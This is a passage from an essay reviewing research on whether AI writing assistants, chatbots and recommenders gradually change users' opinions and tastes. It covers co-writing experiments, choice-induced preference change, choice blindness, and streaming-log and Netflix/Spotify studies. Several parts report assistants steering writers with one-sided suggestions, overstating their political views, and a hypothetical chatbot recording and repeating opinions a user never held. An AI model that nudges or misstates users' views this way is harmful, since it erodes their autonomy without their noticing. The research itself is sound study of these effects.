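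The odds that a topic appeared in a person's post were 3.97 times as high if the person had seen at least one suggestion on it. When the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. These figures are harder to interpret because the assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. Someone who begins a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying, so the writer's own choice of topic probably explains some of the association. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence isn't strictly causal.

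Reactive writing could explain how people who accept none of an assistant's suggestions are still influenced by them. One participant who disliked an assistant's rosy suggestions deleted them and argued against them, and so wrote about the topics the assistant had raised. In other cases, a rejected suggestion prompted a similar thought, which the person then put in their own words. Neither kind of influence is measured by counting accepted suggestions.

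### Control over each sentence

The interviewees felt in control throughout. One admitted moving away from a neutral position but wasn't troubled by it, saying, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." This participant was applying something very close to a per-interaction test to each suggestion, and was right that every sentence was easy to remove. Another said they hadn't been influenced, since they had turned some suggestions down.

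Participants couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered. Suppose a writer agrees with five points in favour of social media and five against it, but has room for only five in her post. On her own, she would probably include some of each. If an assistant offers her only the five against, she can check each one honestly, accept them all, and write an entirely critical post while believing every sentence. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

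Saghai's fuller account of easy resistance might catch this, because it requires that the person be able to notice the pressure as well as stop herself from following it. Most people in these experiments did not notice that the suggestions were one-sided, and those who had been told about the bias shifted just as much. So a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the biased assistant fails Saghai's test even though each suggestion is easy to reject. But to discover the bias, the reviewer would have to look at many suggestions together. A sentence about online harassment is a sensible suggestion for someone writing about social media, and the only problem with it is that the sentences before and after it lean the same way.

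Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help. This fits the interviews because it restores the step that the suggestions interrupted, but none of these experiments tested whether writing first protects people's opinions.

### Text that people are free to edit

Inline completions interrupt a writer before she has finished thinking. An assistant that drafts a whole paragraph from her notes leaves her more time to form a view and correct the draft. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how much people correct such drafts. They used ordinary assistants (versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek) with no hidden instruction to take a side.

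In the main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's full paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23% of the time, usually in minor ways. When asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they chose the AI's in 63% of cases. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no effort. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better.

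Yet readers rated writers who had AI help as more extreme in their political opinions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and as more confident, by 7.8 points. The more than 10,000 readers didn't know who or what had written the paragraphs. When the researchers described possible effects like these, most writers said they wouldn't want an AI to make them seem more extreme, but they had approved paragraphs that did. The differences were smaller, but still present, when the AI worked from a writer's full paragraph.

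Writers seem to accept the AI's exaggeration even when they know about the risk. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a notice before they could edit the paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. In some cases, the notice warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw a notice edited no more often than those who didn't, and preferred the AI's version about as much. Changing the AI's output worked better. The researchers generated several drafts and selected the one they predicted would stay closest to the writer's stance, which cut the exaggeration by more than half. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the change, probably because the selected drafts also sounded less confident and less clear. A company that wants people to like its assistant therefore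 has a reason not to make this change.

Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. Their results are still relevant to drift because they show that letting writers edit the text may accomplish little. If a person tends to adopt the views she has written down, an assistant that regularly overstates her opinions could gradually make them more extreme. As with sycophantic chatbots, a study of average opinion might miss this. Some people might edit more carefully when the text matters to them, whereas a paid participant writing about a randomly chosen proposal has little to lose if a paragraph slightly misstates her view.

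Other effects went in the same direction for everyone. AI help made writers seem friendlier, much more optimistic and less angry. The three assistants had very similar effects and never pushed readers' impressions in clearly opposite directions. This is evidence that assistants share a bias, at least in tone, which makes using several of them a poor protection against drift. The woman could switch to another company's email assistant and probably still sound more cheerful than she would unaided.

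AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions on the proposals about 1.4 points further than human-written ones did, and about 2.9 points further where the AI had most altered how the writer came across. Someone who never uses a writing assistant may therefore still be influenced by one through other people's messages.

### From one session to a year

The main weakness of the attitude experiments as evidence about accumulation is that the researchers made the assistants strongly one-sided, whereas ordinary assistants are less predictable. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of that year's Swedish election, treats bias as dependent on the model, the issue, the language and the user's request, among other things. Everyday use may also differ because, without the second hidden instruction, the model in the 2023 experiment tended to go along with writers who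 argued strongly. An assistant like that would more often reinforce a person's view than oppose it.

An unbiased assistant may have no such effect. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) mentions a 2023 study in which students used an AI to help with reviews of one another's work in German. The suggestions contained no significant gender bias, and neither did the students' text. A bias against stereotypes doesn't always transfer to the writer's text. The same paper describes work by Baumler and Daumé (2026), in which people's stories stayed stereotypical even when the model suggested words that contradicted the stereotype.

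A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the bias matters. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of full-sentence suggestions favoured one side and at most 6% favoured the other, a difference of at least 80 percentage points. Suppose an ordinary assistant's suggestions on some issue split 55 to 45, a difference of 10 points, and that the effect on attitudes is proportional to the difference. Then a session that would have moved someone by 0.2 SD moves her by about 0.025 SD. If she writes about the issue once a week, the retention formula gives these ceilings:

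| Weekly retention | Strongly biased assistant (0.2 SD a session) | Slightly biased assistant (0.025 SD a session) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 0.8 | 1.0 SD | 0.13 SD |
| 0.95 | 4.0 SD | 0.5 SD |

The largest figures for the strongly biased assistant are surely too high, since people's views would reach the end of the scale or people would lose patience with the assistant. The other column is more informative because it shows that even a slight bias could produce a medium-sized shift if retention is high. Few people write about fracking every week, though, so repeated influence is more plausible for something like tone, which is part of every email.

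Nobody seems to have measured the retention rate for co-writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably transient, but they did not run a later survey to confirm it. They did contact their participants again to explain the study and offer a balanced summary of the issue, and 1,469 responded. Dolan notes that the 2026 experiments also measured only short-term effects, which leaves open whether the shift lasts and whether repeated exposure would increase it.

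The closest evidence comes from studies of other outcomes or other kinds of influence. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over seven days, some with ChatGPT and some without. Those who used ChatGPT had more creative ideas, but their ideas also became increasingly alike. The gain in creativity vanished when the researchers took ChatGPT away, while the similarity remained 30 days after the experiment ended. This suggests that repeated use can have lasting effects that the user never asked for. But the study was small, and it measured the ideas people produced, not what they believed or wanted.

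A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), tracked people's attitudes after conversations in which a chatbot argued for unpopular policies, such as a legal market in kidneys. Most of the changes remained a week later. By seven weeks, only arguments told as stories had a lasting effect, although an overall shift was detectable at eighteen weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. If vividness makes such changes last, the effects of autocomplete might fade sooner, because few people will vividly remember a suggestion they barely noticed.

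Repeated use could also change how much each suggestion influences the writer. Within one short post, two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed went from reading the suggestions in full for the first few sentences to trusting them and accepting them without reading to the end. Three others became increasingly irritated. Outside an experiment, people who find an assistant annoying can switch it off, so those still using it after a year will mostly be people who trust it.

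## Does accepting a suggestion change what a person wants?

The co-writing experiments showed that a suggestion can influence even someone who refuses it, but accepting it may have a further effect. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that choosing an option makes people like it more, which they call choice-induced preference change. If this happens with AI suggestions, each ambient track the woman lets her speaker play will make her like ambient music slightly more and accept the next track slightly more readily.

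### Rating, choosing and rating again

The psychologist Jack Brehm ran the first free-choice experiment in 1956. Participants rated a set of items, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated all the items again. The second time, they tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes how researchers have repeated the experiment with music albums, posters, jobs and political candidates, and have tried versions of it on people with amnesia, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys.

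One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. Someone who picks Greece over Thailand for a holiday gives up what she liked about Thailand and accepts what she disliked about Greece. She can ease the discomfort by deciding that Greece was clearly better. The other explanation is self-perception, which doesn't require discomfort. On this account, people work out what they like partly by observing what they do, so she concludes that she must like Greece because she picked it.

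The two explanations make different predictions about AI suggestions. Letting a song play takes so little effort that it should cause hardly any dissonance, but a listener could still take it as a sign of her taste. Kanwal and Tran conclude from later research that choices change preferences most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Saghai's criterion of easy resistance becomes unreliable in largely the same cases.

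### Ratings that spread without any change

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that Brehm's design would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and the researcher learns more from a choice about what the person liked all along.

Suppose 100 people each rate albums A and B at 7 out of 10. Their ratings are slightly off. Half of them really like A at 8 and B at 6, and the other half the reverse. Nobody's liking changes during the experiment. When they choose, three out of four pick the album they really like more. If errors in the second ratings average out, the results are:

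average second rating of the chosen album = 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5

average second rating of the rejected album = 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.5

The chosen album appears to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point, the pattern Brehm reported. Izuma and Murayama got the same pattern from simulated participants with fixed preferences. In their simulation, the ratings also moved further apart after hard choices than after easy ones, which psychologists had taken as a sign of dissonance.

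Chen and Risen tested their argument by moving the choice to the end for half of their participants. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints. Half then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all fifteen again. The other half ranked the prints twice before making that choice. On average, the two prints moved 2.20 places apart in favour of the chosen print in the first group, and 1.75 places apart in favour of the print they later chose in the second. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the choice can't have caused the movement in the second group because it came afterwards.

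In a second experiment, 100 people knew that they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved 1.94 places apart when the choice came first and 0.94 when it came last, a difference just short of statistical significance, so perhaps half of the apparent effect was real. Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof of their argument is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. The experiments don't depend on the proof.

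The same mistake is easy to make with records of AI use, because people who accept a jazz recommendation and then play more jazz may have liked jazz all along.

### Choices that reveal nothing

One way round the problem is to have people make a choice that can't reflect what they already like. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had 21 people rate 80 holiday destinations, then told them that pairs of the names would flash on a screen too briefly to see. Participants pressed a button to pick the left or right name, but the screen had shown only nonsense characters. They then saw two destinations, with a star above the one they had supposedly picked. They later rated the picked destinations higher than they had at first, while their ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further experiments, with 39 people in all, a computer openly made the choice,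 and ratings of both options stayed the same.

A choice seems to change people's preferences only if they believe they made it. Sharot and colleagues think either dissonance or self-perception could explain this. However, the samples were small and the choices were hypothetical. Sharot said in Medical Xpress' *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010) that the effect was much smaller than with ordinary choices, which suggests that Chen and Risen were right about much of the older evidence.

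Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies whose designs avoid the artefact. Across 2,191 participants, choosing had an effect of 0.40 SD, and they found no evidence that selective publication explained it. This is the best evidence that choosing changes preferences, but it would be a mistake to put 0.4 into the retention formula as the effect of accepting one song. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, choosing first added one place to the gap between two prints out of fifteen. This equals 0.38 SD because the SD there describes how much people's rankings moved, not how widely their tastes differ.

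Choosing an option may not change preferences in every kind of decision. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment that found no effect of merely choosing, at least for decisions involving risk. Gambles come with stated odds and prizes, so people may learn less about themselves from picking one than from picking a holiday or a song.

### Does it matter whether people feel free to refuse?

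Dissonance theory makes a prediction that is a problem for the per-interaction test. In experiments on induced compliance, researchers get people to act against their own attitudes, usually by writing an essay for a position they oppose, and then check whether their attitudes have changed. According to the usual version of the theory, attitudes change more when people feel they could have refused, because people who feel they had no choice can blame the instruction. If this is right, a suggestion that is easy to refuse will have more effect on the people who accept it than one that is hard to refuse.

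Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the prediction with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most labs asked about raising tuition fees, which students strongly opposed. Some participants had up to five minutes to write arguments for the increase, after an experimenter reminded them that taking part was completely up to them and had them sign a form. Others simply got the instruction to write. A third group also heard the reminder, but suggested other topics for the university to look into. Most participants had given their opinion at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how far each had moved on a nine-point scale:

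| What they wrote | Reminded that they could refuse | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy | Yes | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy | No | 4.44 | 0.97 |
| Other topics | Yes | 6.91 | 0.47 |

Writing against their own view raised people's support for the policy by 0.31 SD more than writing about something else did. They still opposed it on average, with support at about 2.6 out of 9. The reminder made people feel much freer, by 0.77 SD, but it changed the shift in attitudes by only 0.017 SD, and the data suggest that an effect much larger than 0.1 SD is unlikely.

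Critics replied that the group without a reminder still felt moderately free, so the experiment never tested people who felt they had no choice. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this is possible but point out that several earlier studies reported the classic effect even though their low-choice groups had felt freer still. Most of those studies had fewer than 30 people in each condition. One group of critics reanalysed the data and found that writers who felt freer had also changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't show that feeling free caused the change, because people with strong opinions may feel less free when they argue against them and may also be harder to persuade.

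It is also unclear why the essays worked. The writers felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the comparison group, as dissonance theory predicts, but those who felt worst ended up less favourable to the policy. The writers may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. If so, accepting a ready-made sentence should have less effect than composing one, because the writer does less of the thinking.

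The result is mixed for a per-interaction test. Ease of refusal did affect whether people went along, since 11% of those who heard the reminder refused or didn't follow the instructions, compared with 6% of those who didn't hear it. But among people who wrote the essay as asked, support rose by about the same amount in both groups (1.05 and 0.96 points). A "skip" button may therefore protect only the people who press it. The results also didn't support the classic theory's more worrying prediction, that complying has a stronger effect when people are free to refuse.

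This seems to conflict with the finding by Sharot and colleagues that a choice has no effect when a computer makes it. The two findings could both be right if, for their preferences to change, people must do something themselves but needn't feel that they could easily have done otherwise. Everyone who followed the instructions in the tuition experiment came up with their own arguments, whereas the people watching the computer only reported which destination it had picked. If so, the woman's speaker is the least likely of her three systems to change her through acceptance, because the music starts without her choosing it. Following her chatbot's advice about her brother would be a much clearer case of doing something herself.

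### Defending choices they did not make

People can also be wrong about what they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most a third of the swaps, even counting those where they only claimed afterwards that something had seemed odd. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

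Participants then chose from the same pairs again, this time without any swaps. They picked their original face 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap before and 56.6% of the time if there had. When they had not noticed the swap, they picked it only 43.8% of the time, so they now chose the face they had first rejected more often than not. Some of this shift could come from trying to stay consistent with what they remembered choosing. But it also appeared at the end, when they rated the faces one at a time. They rated the originally chosen face 1.2 points out of 10 higher than the other without a swap, but only 0.2 points higher with one.

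Existing preferences can't explain these results in the way Chen and Risen described, because the experimenters decided which choices to reverse. Most of the final shift came from people liking the supposedly chosen face more, and there was little sign that they liked the other one less. Sharot and colleagues found the same asymmetry. If it holds for AI suggestions, refusing one ambient track won't undo the effect of accepting another.

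The method also works on political opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed people during a Swedish election campaign, secretly altered their answers to place them in the opposite political camp, and then asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and Johansson and colleagues describe the effect on voting intentions as strong. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily. The researchers believe people took their supposed answers as evidence of what they thought, an explanation close to self-perception.

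An AI system could produce similar false feedback by accident. A chatbot's notes on earlier conversations might record that the woman finds her brother exhausting when she only agreed that he can be. If the chatbot later repeats this as her opinion, she may accept it and give reasons for it. Nobody in these experiments tried to persuade the participants, so a reviewer looking for persuasive messages would find none.

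The evidence on how long such changes last is inconsistent. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, found no difference in ratings of the faces two weeks later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make* describes a study by Sharot and colleagues in which preferences still reflected people's choices three years afterwards. Under the retention model, the first result would mean that only suggestions arriving within days of one another add up, while the second would allow nearly all of them to.

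### From one acceptance to the next

For acceptance to cause preference drift, accepting an AI's suggestion must make a person like what it suggested more, and liking it more must make her more likely to accept the next similar suggestion. The system must then respond by offering more of the same.

Direct evidence shows that people accept AI suggestions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that people making moral decisions followed AI recommendations about as often as they followed a human majority, provided the AI gave reasons. Participants who saw reasons were also more satisfied with their answers. How systems respond to users is well documented too, and recommenders such as Yandex's learn from every play.

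The evidence that accepting an option makes people like it more comes from studies of holiday destinations, faces and art prints. No experiment yet seems to have randomly varied whether people accept an AI's suggestion, or which option an AI sets as the default, and then measured what they want. Studies with AI come close but don't isolate the effect of accepting a suggestion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues described earlier, the adviser's arguments could have changed people's ratings whether or not they took its advice.

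*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closest to testing repeated choices. Five-minute conversations with an AI over 28 days raised the preference for AI in personal conversations from 25.4% to 31.9%, and lowered the preference for humans from 82.1% to 76.5%. People became more likely to pick an AI next time even if they had not chosen one at first. This supports the later part of the loop, in which using an AI makes people more likely to use one again. But it also suggests that experience alone can produce the change, in which case accepting the suggestion matters only because it leads to the experience.

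An experiment could separate the effect of choosing a track from the effect of hearing it by adapting older methods. One group of listeners could choose between two unlabelled buttons on a speaker, with chance deciding which track each button plays, while another group hears the same tracks without choosing. Any extra liking in the first group would come from the choice. Researchers could also adapt choice blindness experiments to writing assistants. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of text responses and on some trials had to justify one they had not selected. Researchers could repeat this with two AI drafts of an email and ask a month later which style the writer prefers.

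Even if every step holds, the loop may not add much. Let *a* be the chance that a person accepts a suggestion at the start, *g* the gain in liking from each acceptance, and *b* the increase in her chance of accepting for each SD of extra liking. With retention ρ between suggestions, her extra liking L settles where each suggestion adds, on average, what she loses before the next:

L = g(a + bL) / (1 − ρ), which gives L = ga / (1 − ρ − gb)

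Suppose the speaker offers the woman one ambient track a day and she accepts one in ten. Each acceptance adds 0.01 SD to her liking for ambient music, and 95% of any shift survives each week. If her acceptance rate stays fixed, her liking settles 0.14 SD above where it began. If each SD of extra liking makes her 20 percentage points more likely to accept, it settles 0.19 SD above. The increase is modest because a shift this small raises her acceptance rate by only about 4 percentage points.

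The result depends much more on how the recommender reacts. If it starts offering her two ambient tracks a day, her liking settles at about 0.60 SD, roughly three times as high, although she still refuses nearly four out of five. These figures assume that every acceptance adds as much as the last, which is unlikely to hold for long.

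## Do recommender logs show tastes narrowing over time?

If a recommender responds to every accepted track by offering more like it, a listener should hear less and less variety. People who worry about this often call it a filter bubble. Taste narrowing, a fall over time in the variety of what one person consumes, should be easier to detect than most kinds of drift because streaming companies record nearly everything their users play. But whether researchers find narrowing depends on how they measure variety and what they compare the recommender with.

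### Measuring variety

One method measures how different the items a person consumes are from one another. Researchers represent each item as a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists, and calculate the distance between the lists. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) did this for TikTok videos by running the picture and sound through an AI model. Two clips about video games were 28 units apart, and each was about 58 from a clip of a musical event. If the average distance between the videos someone watches falls from month to month, her viewing has narrowed.

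Another method sorts items into categories and calculates the entropy of a person's plays, which is higher the more evenly she spreads them:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the share of her plays in category 1, and so on. Entropy is 0 if she plays only one category, 0.69 if she divides her plays equally between two, and 1.39 if she divides them equally among four.

Neither measure describes how alike people are. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with four users and four items. At first each user consumes a different item. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. In the table, overlap is the number of items both users in a pair have consumed, divided by the number at least one of them has consumed (the Jaccard index).

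| What the four users consume | Entropy for each user | Overlap between any two users | Entropy of everyone's plays combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / B / C / D | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| AB / AB / AB / AB | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |

Each of the four users now consumes a wider variety, but all four consume exactly the same things and nobody consumes C or D. Each person's consumption can also narrow while people grow less alike. A claim that recommenders "reduce diversity" could mean that each person consumes less variety or that people become more alike, but only the first bears on whether tastes narrow.

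Tastes can also drift without narrowing. Suppose 70% of the woman's plays in January are folk and 30% ambient, and by December the shares are reversed. Her entropy is 0.61 in both months, so a study of narrowing would miss the change in her favourite genre.

### What the logs show

Early log studies had mixed results. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), Nguyen and colleagues found that users of the film site MovieLens who followed its recommendations narrowed less than those who didn't. But according to Holtz and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that Spotify users' own choices were more diverse than what they heard through algorithms, and that users whose listening became more diverse did so by moving away from algorithmic listening.

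In a more recent and more detailed study of TikTok by Masood and colleagues, a hundred people donated their viewing histories, averaging about 39,000 videos each. The researchers sorted the videos into 100 clusters, such as pets or make-up tutorials, and followed each person for up to 160 days. On an average day, TikTok recommended videos from about 52 clusters, but people spent half their viewing time on only five. About four of those five were different the next day, and over the whole period a person's top five clusters took up only about a fifth of their viewing time. The share of viewing time spent on each day's top clusters stayed flat, so viewing, though narrow within a day, did not become narrower over the months.

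Some of the daily turnover is probably chance, because the top five would change even for someone with fixed tastes who watched a few hundred videos a day. The flat trend is more informative, but the donors were already regular users, so the histories could easily miss any narrowing in the first weeks after they joined. The donors were also volunteers, and 96% were under 35.

Tests with new accounts suggest that feeds narrow early on. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) set up bots with different interests and saw the diversity of content decline gradually as the bots used the feed. *PersonaAct* (2026) reports a similar decline on the Chinese video site Bilibili, where AI agents imitated users on fresh accounts. These results are compatible with the flat trend among established users if a feed narrows while the system is learning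 about someone and then levels off. They also show that a feed can narrow without any change in taste, since no human taste was involved.

A week of logs from another short-video platform, described in *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025), shows no clear narrowing among people who watched at least three videos a day. Among lighter users, a measure of narrowness based on how many categories they had covered rose steadily. But someone who watches two videos a day can't cover many categories, so the rise may be due more to how little they watched than to their tastes.

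Over much longer periods, listening seems to narrow. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 years of data from Last.fm, a site that records what people play on other services. The University of Primorska, where two of the researchers work, puts the sample at more than 40,000 users and half a billion plays. Nautilus reports that younger people explored widely, but as people aged, their listening narrowed and followed their personal histories more.

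### Why logs alone can't settle the matter

Tastes settle with age, so the Last.fm result may not be an effect of recommenders, even though they spread during the same years. *Universality of preference behaviors in online music-listener bipartite networks* (2022) found that Chinese listeners were most attached to songs from when they were about 13, and cites a similar result for Spotify users in the United States. If adults keep returning to the music of their teens, many people's logs will narrow whether or not software recommends anything. To separate the effect of recommenders from that of age, a study has to compare people of the same age who had different recommenders, which a log of one service rarely allows.

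Tastes may also change slowly even when a person's surroundings change. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) compared listeners who had moved to another state with similar people who had stayed. The movers' tastes still resembled those of their old home state and had shifted only slightly, if at all, towards the new one. Their listening was about as diverse as that of those who stayed. This gives some reason to doubt that a recommender could transform an adult's taste in a few months, although a recommender, unlike a new neighbourhood, can influence every play. A recommender trained on the movers' old plays might also have helped keep their tastes from changing.

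Self-selection is a further problem for both early studies. MovieLens users who followed recommendations may have been more curious to begin with. A Spotify user who wants undemanding music while she works may let the algorithm choose it, but search for albums herself at the weekend. Her algorithmic listening would be less varied because of what she wanted at the time, even if the algorithm had no effect on her tastes.

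A log of plays also mixes what a person wanted with what the system offered:

share of plays in a genre ∝ share of offers in that genre × chance that she accepts one

Suppose a listener accepts half of the tracks her speaker offers in each of three genres: folk, ambient and jazz. If the speaker offers the genres equally, the entropy of her plays is 1.10. If it switches to 80% ambient and 10% each of folk and jazz, the entropy falls to 0.64, although she still accepts half of the tracks in each genre. A researcher who had only her plays would probably conclude that she was losing interest in folk and jazz. The researcher would also need a record of what the speaker offered to see that her acceptance rates hadn't changed.

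Recording what a recommender offers helps less when it has almost stopped offering a genre. Researchers then can't tell from the log how much users would have liked that genre, as with the celebrity videos in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

### Randomised tests

Randomly assigning recommenders to users controls for both age and self-selection. The best-known experiment of this kind that measured variety within each person is the Spotify test that Holtz and colleagues describe. For two weeks in spring 2019, 852,937 paying users in 17 countries saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. None had streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify before. A model chose one group's podcasts, using their music listening and demographic details to predict which ones they would follow. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and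 country.

Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. Among people who streamed at least one, entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Differences between people rose by about 6%. So each listener's choices were narrower and listeners were less alike. This is the opposite of what happened in the four-user example.

The fall in entropy could partly reflect a change in who listened, because personalisation raised the number of podcast listeners by 36%, and the newcomers may have had narrower interests than people who would have listened anyway. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either row, and found that their entropy also fell, by 0.07. Across everyone, including people who streamed nothing and so had an entropy of zero, average entropy rose by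 21%. A company could truthfully report that rise as an increase in diversity, but it happened mostly because more people streamed podcasts at all.

The category labels are a weaker part of the study. A podcast can carry several labels, and the researchers split each stream equally among them. Someone who plays a single podcast with four labels has an entropy of 1.39, while someone who plays three podcasts labelled only "comedy" has an entropy of 0. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from personalised rows containing podcasts with fewer labels.

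A newer and much larger test appears to show the opposite. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Some kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others received every improvement Netflix released during the test. Subscribers with the improved version played 0.62% more in total but 1.2% more distinct titles, so their viewing was slightly more varied. These effects held steady or grew over time. Across all subscribers, viewing moved away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, and the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

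The result may differ from Spotify's because Netflix compared a good personalised recommender with a slightly better one, whereas Spotify compared personalisation with a list of popular podcasts. The studies also counted different things. A viewer who watches four crime dramas instead of three has played more titles, but her taste is no broader, and Aridor and colleagues' main results don't include the variety of genres each person watched. Aridor and colleagues all worked for Netflix at the time, which gave them access to the data but is also a reason to want similar tests from outsiders.

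The two experiments share one finding, that better personalisation spread consumption across more of the catalogue. In the podcast experiment, listening became less concentrated on the most popular shows. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a statistical model of Netflix viewing. It estimates that today's recommender produces much more diverse consumption than a popularity ranking would, and that recommending titles at random would reduce engagement by 16% while barely increasing diversity.

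Other field experiments have found mixed effects on individuals. Holtz and colleagues cite two. In one, by Claussen and colleagues, personalisation reduced the variety of what each person read on a news site, even in sections that weren't personalised. In the other, by Lee and Hosanagar, introducing recommendations maintained or increased the variety of what each person consumed, but made consumption as a whole less diverse. Averaging these results into a single effect of recommenders would be a mistake, because the products, algorithms and comparison groups differ.

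### Simulated feedback loops

Most experiments last for weeks, and companies retrain their recommenders on users' choices for years. Researchers use simulations to explore what that might do. In Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), 100 simulated users each choose one item at every step. Each user has a fixed liking for every item and picks the one with the highest score:

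score = what she knows of her liking for the item × (position in the list)^−0.8

The item in tenth place gets about 16% of the weight of the item in first place, so she will choose it over the first only if she expects to like it more than six times as much. The researchers got similar results with other weights. Position influences her choice, and the recommender then treats that choice as evidence of liking.

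When the researchers trained the recommender only once, users soon became slightly more alike than they would have been with a recommender that knew their true preferences, but the difference then faded. When they retrained it at every step on the choices it had influenced, users kept growing more alike, without a matching gain in how much they liked what they consumed. Users who benefited least from the system tended to become most like their nearest neighbours.

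Chaney and colleagues held the simulated users' preferences fixed, so only their behaviour converged. A user who liked folk kept liking it, however rarely the system offered it. They also conclude that retraining leads people to consume a narrower range of items, but they measured overlap between people, which can rise while each person's range widens, as in the four-user example.

The result also depends on how the researchers measured overlap. They paired each user with the person the recommender considered most similar, and these pairs could change whenever it was retrained. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) paired users by their true preferences instead and no longer found that every recommender made people more alike than the ideal one did. Both choices are reasonable. But Chaney and colleagues also found convergence when they paired users at random, so the effect doesn't depend entirely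 on the matching.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) examine more directly whether a person's consumption narrows. They started from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, then simulated two more years, retraining the recommender monthly. At each choice, a simulated user followed the recommender with a fixed probability, set between 0 and 100%. Users who relied on it more had more varied consumption, clearly so in the music data, but variety fell over time at every setting.

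The researchers attribute this fall to the feedback loop. That seems doubtful, because the fall also occurred when the probability of taking a recommendation was zero. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were things they had consumed most often before, another 40% were generally popular items, and only 20% were new to them. People who choose like that will build up favourites with or without a recommender, so the finding isn't evidence that recommenders cause the narrowing.

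The Gini coefficient, their measure of variety, rises as consumption becomes less even across the items a person has tried, but it does not measure how many items that is. Someone who has played two artists once each scores 0, the most diverse score possible. A listener with five times as many artists, one played 50 times and nine played once each, scores about 0.75. A rising score may therefore mean that a listener has found a favourite while still exploring.

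### From what people play to what they want

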